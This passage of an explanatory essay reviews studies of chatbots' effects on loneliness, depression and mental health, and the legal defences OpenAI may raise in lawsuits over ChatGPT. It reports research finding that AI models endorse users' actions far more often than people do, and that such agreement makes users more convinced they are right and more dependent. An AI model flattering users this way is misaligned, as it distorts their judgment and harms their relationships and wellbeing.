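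In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI had 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable by the end of the study.

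That result is weaker evidence against OpenAI than it sounds, because the participants chose how much to use ChatGPT, and lonely people may simply have talked to it more. In the randomised part of the study, personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but also tended to make them less dependent. Everyone in the study used ChatGPT, so the study can't show whether they would have been better off without it.

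Surveys have the same problem. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (2026), by Roy Perlis and colleagues, reports a survey of 20,847 American adults. Those who used generative AI daily had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. The survey measured AI use and depression at the same time, so the depression could easily have come first.

The best evidence on a particular chatbot feature is about the tendency to agree with users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 AI models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, those who used an agreeable chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.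 They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

This supports the plaintiffs' claims that a chatbot's agreement can change what people believe, and that users like being agreed with, so a company that trains on their preferences will tend to make its chatbot agree more. But refusing to apologise to a friend is very different from psychosis or suicide. Detecting an effect on such rare outcomes would take a much larger study, and it would be unethical to assign suicidal teenagers to a chatbot that agrees with them.

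Chatbots can also help. Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth tested Therabot, a chatbot they had built for therapy, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. After four weeks, depression symptoms had improved by about 0.85 standard deviations more among users than among people on a waiting list. This is a large effect, though comparisons with a waiting list tend to overstate a treatment's benefit. OpenAI could cite the trial as evidence that talking to a chatbot isn't dangerous in itself. The families could answer that Therabot's designers trained it for therapy and had staff check its messages, which suggests that a safer design was possible.

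### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 was the main legal obstacle in Kaley's case, but it should matter less in the lawsuits against OpenAI, because ChatGPT's replies come from OpenAI's own model rather than from other users. During the argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the law wouldn't protect text that an AI generates. OpenAI could still argue that the model only reworks what users type and what other people have written online, but that argument is weak when the model has composed a new message for one person.

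The families therefore don't need Judge Kuhl's distinction between design and content to get past Section 230, but they may need a similar one to get past the First Amendment, which is likely to be OpenAI's better defence. If a judge thinks ChatGPT's replies are speech, the families might lose, as a California family did in 1988 in a suit over a song about suicide. Judge Conway's refusal to call Character.AI's output speech was provisional and doesn't bind a court in California.

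A good reply to the comparison with the song is that a singer addresses everyone who buys the record without knowing who is listening, whereas ChatGPT answers one person who may have just said that he wants to die. In 2014, Minnesota's Supreme Court struck down a ban on encouraging or advising suicide but upheld the ban on assisting it. By that reasoning, a family whose chat logs contain practical help would have a stronger case than one whose logs contain only gloomy philosophy. The Habib suit, as Habib's lawyers describe it, is largely about such philosophy.

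This defence is weaker against the states, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading statements that a company makes to sell its product. The states can seek penalties for what OpenAI told parents without asking a court to punish anything ChatGPT wrote. An order to make ChatGPT less agreeable would be harder to defend, since OpenAI could argue that the state was telling it which opinions its chatbot may express.
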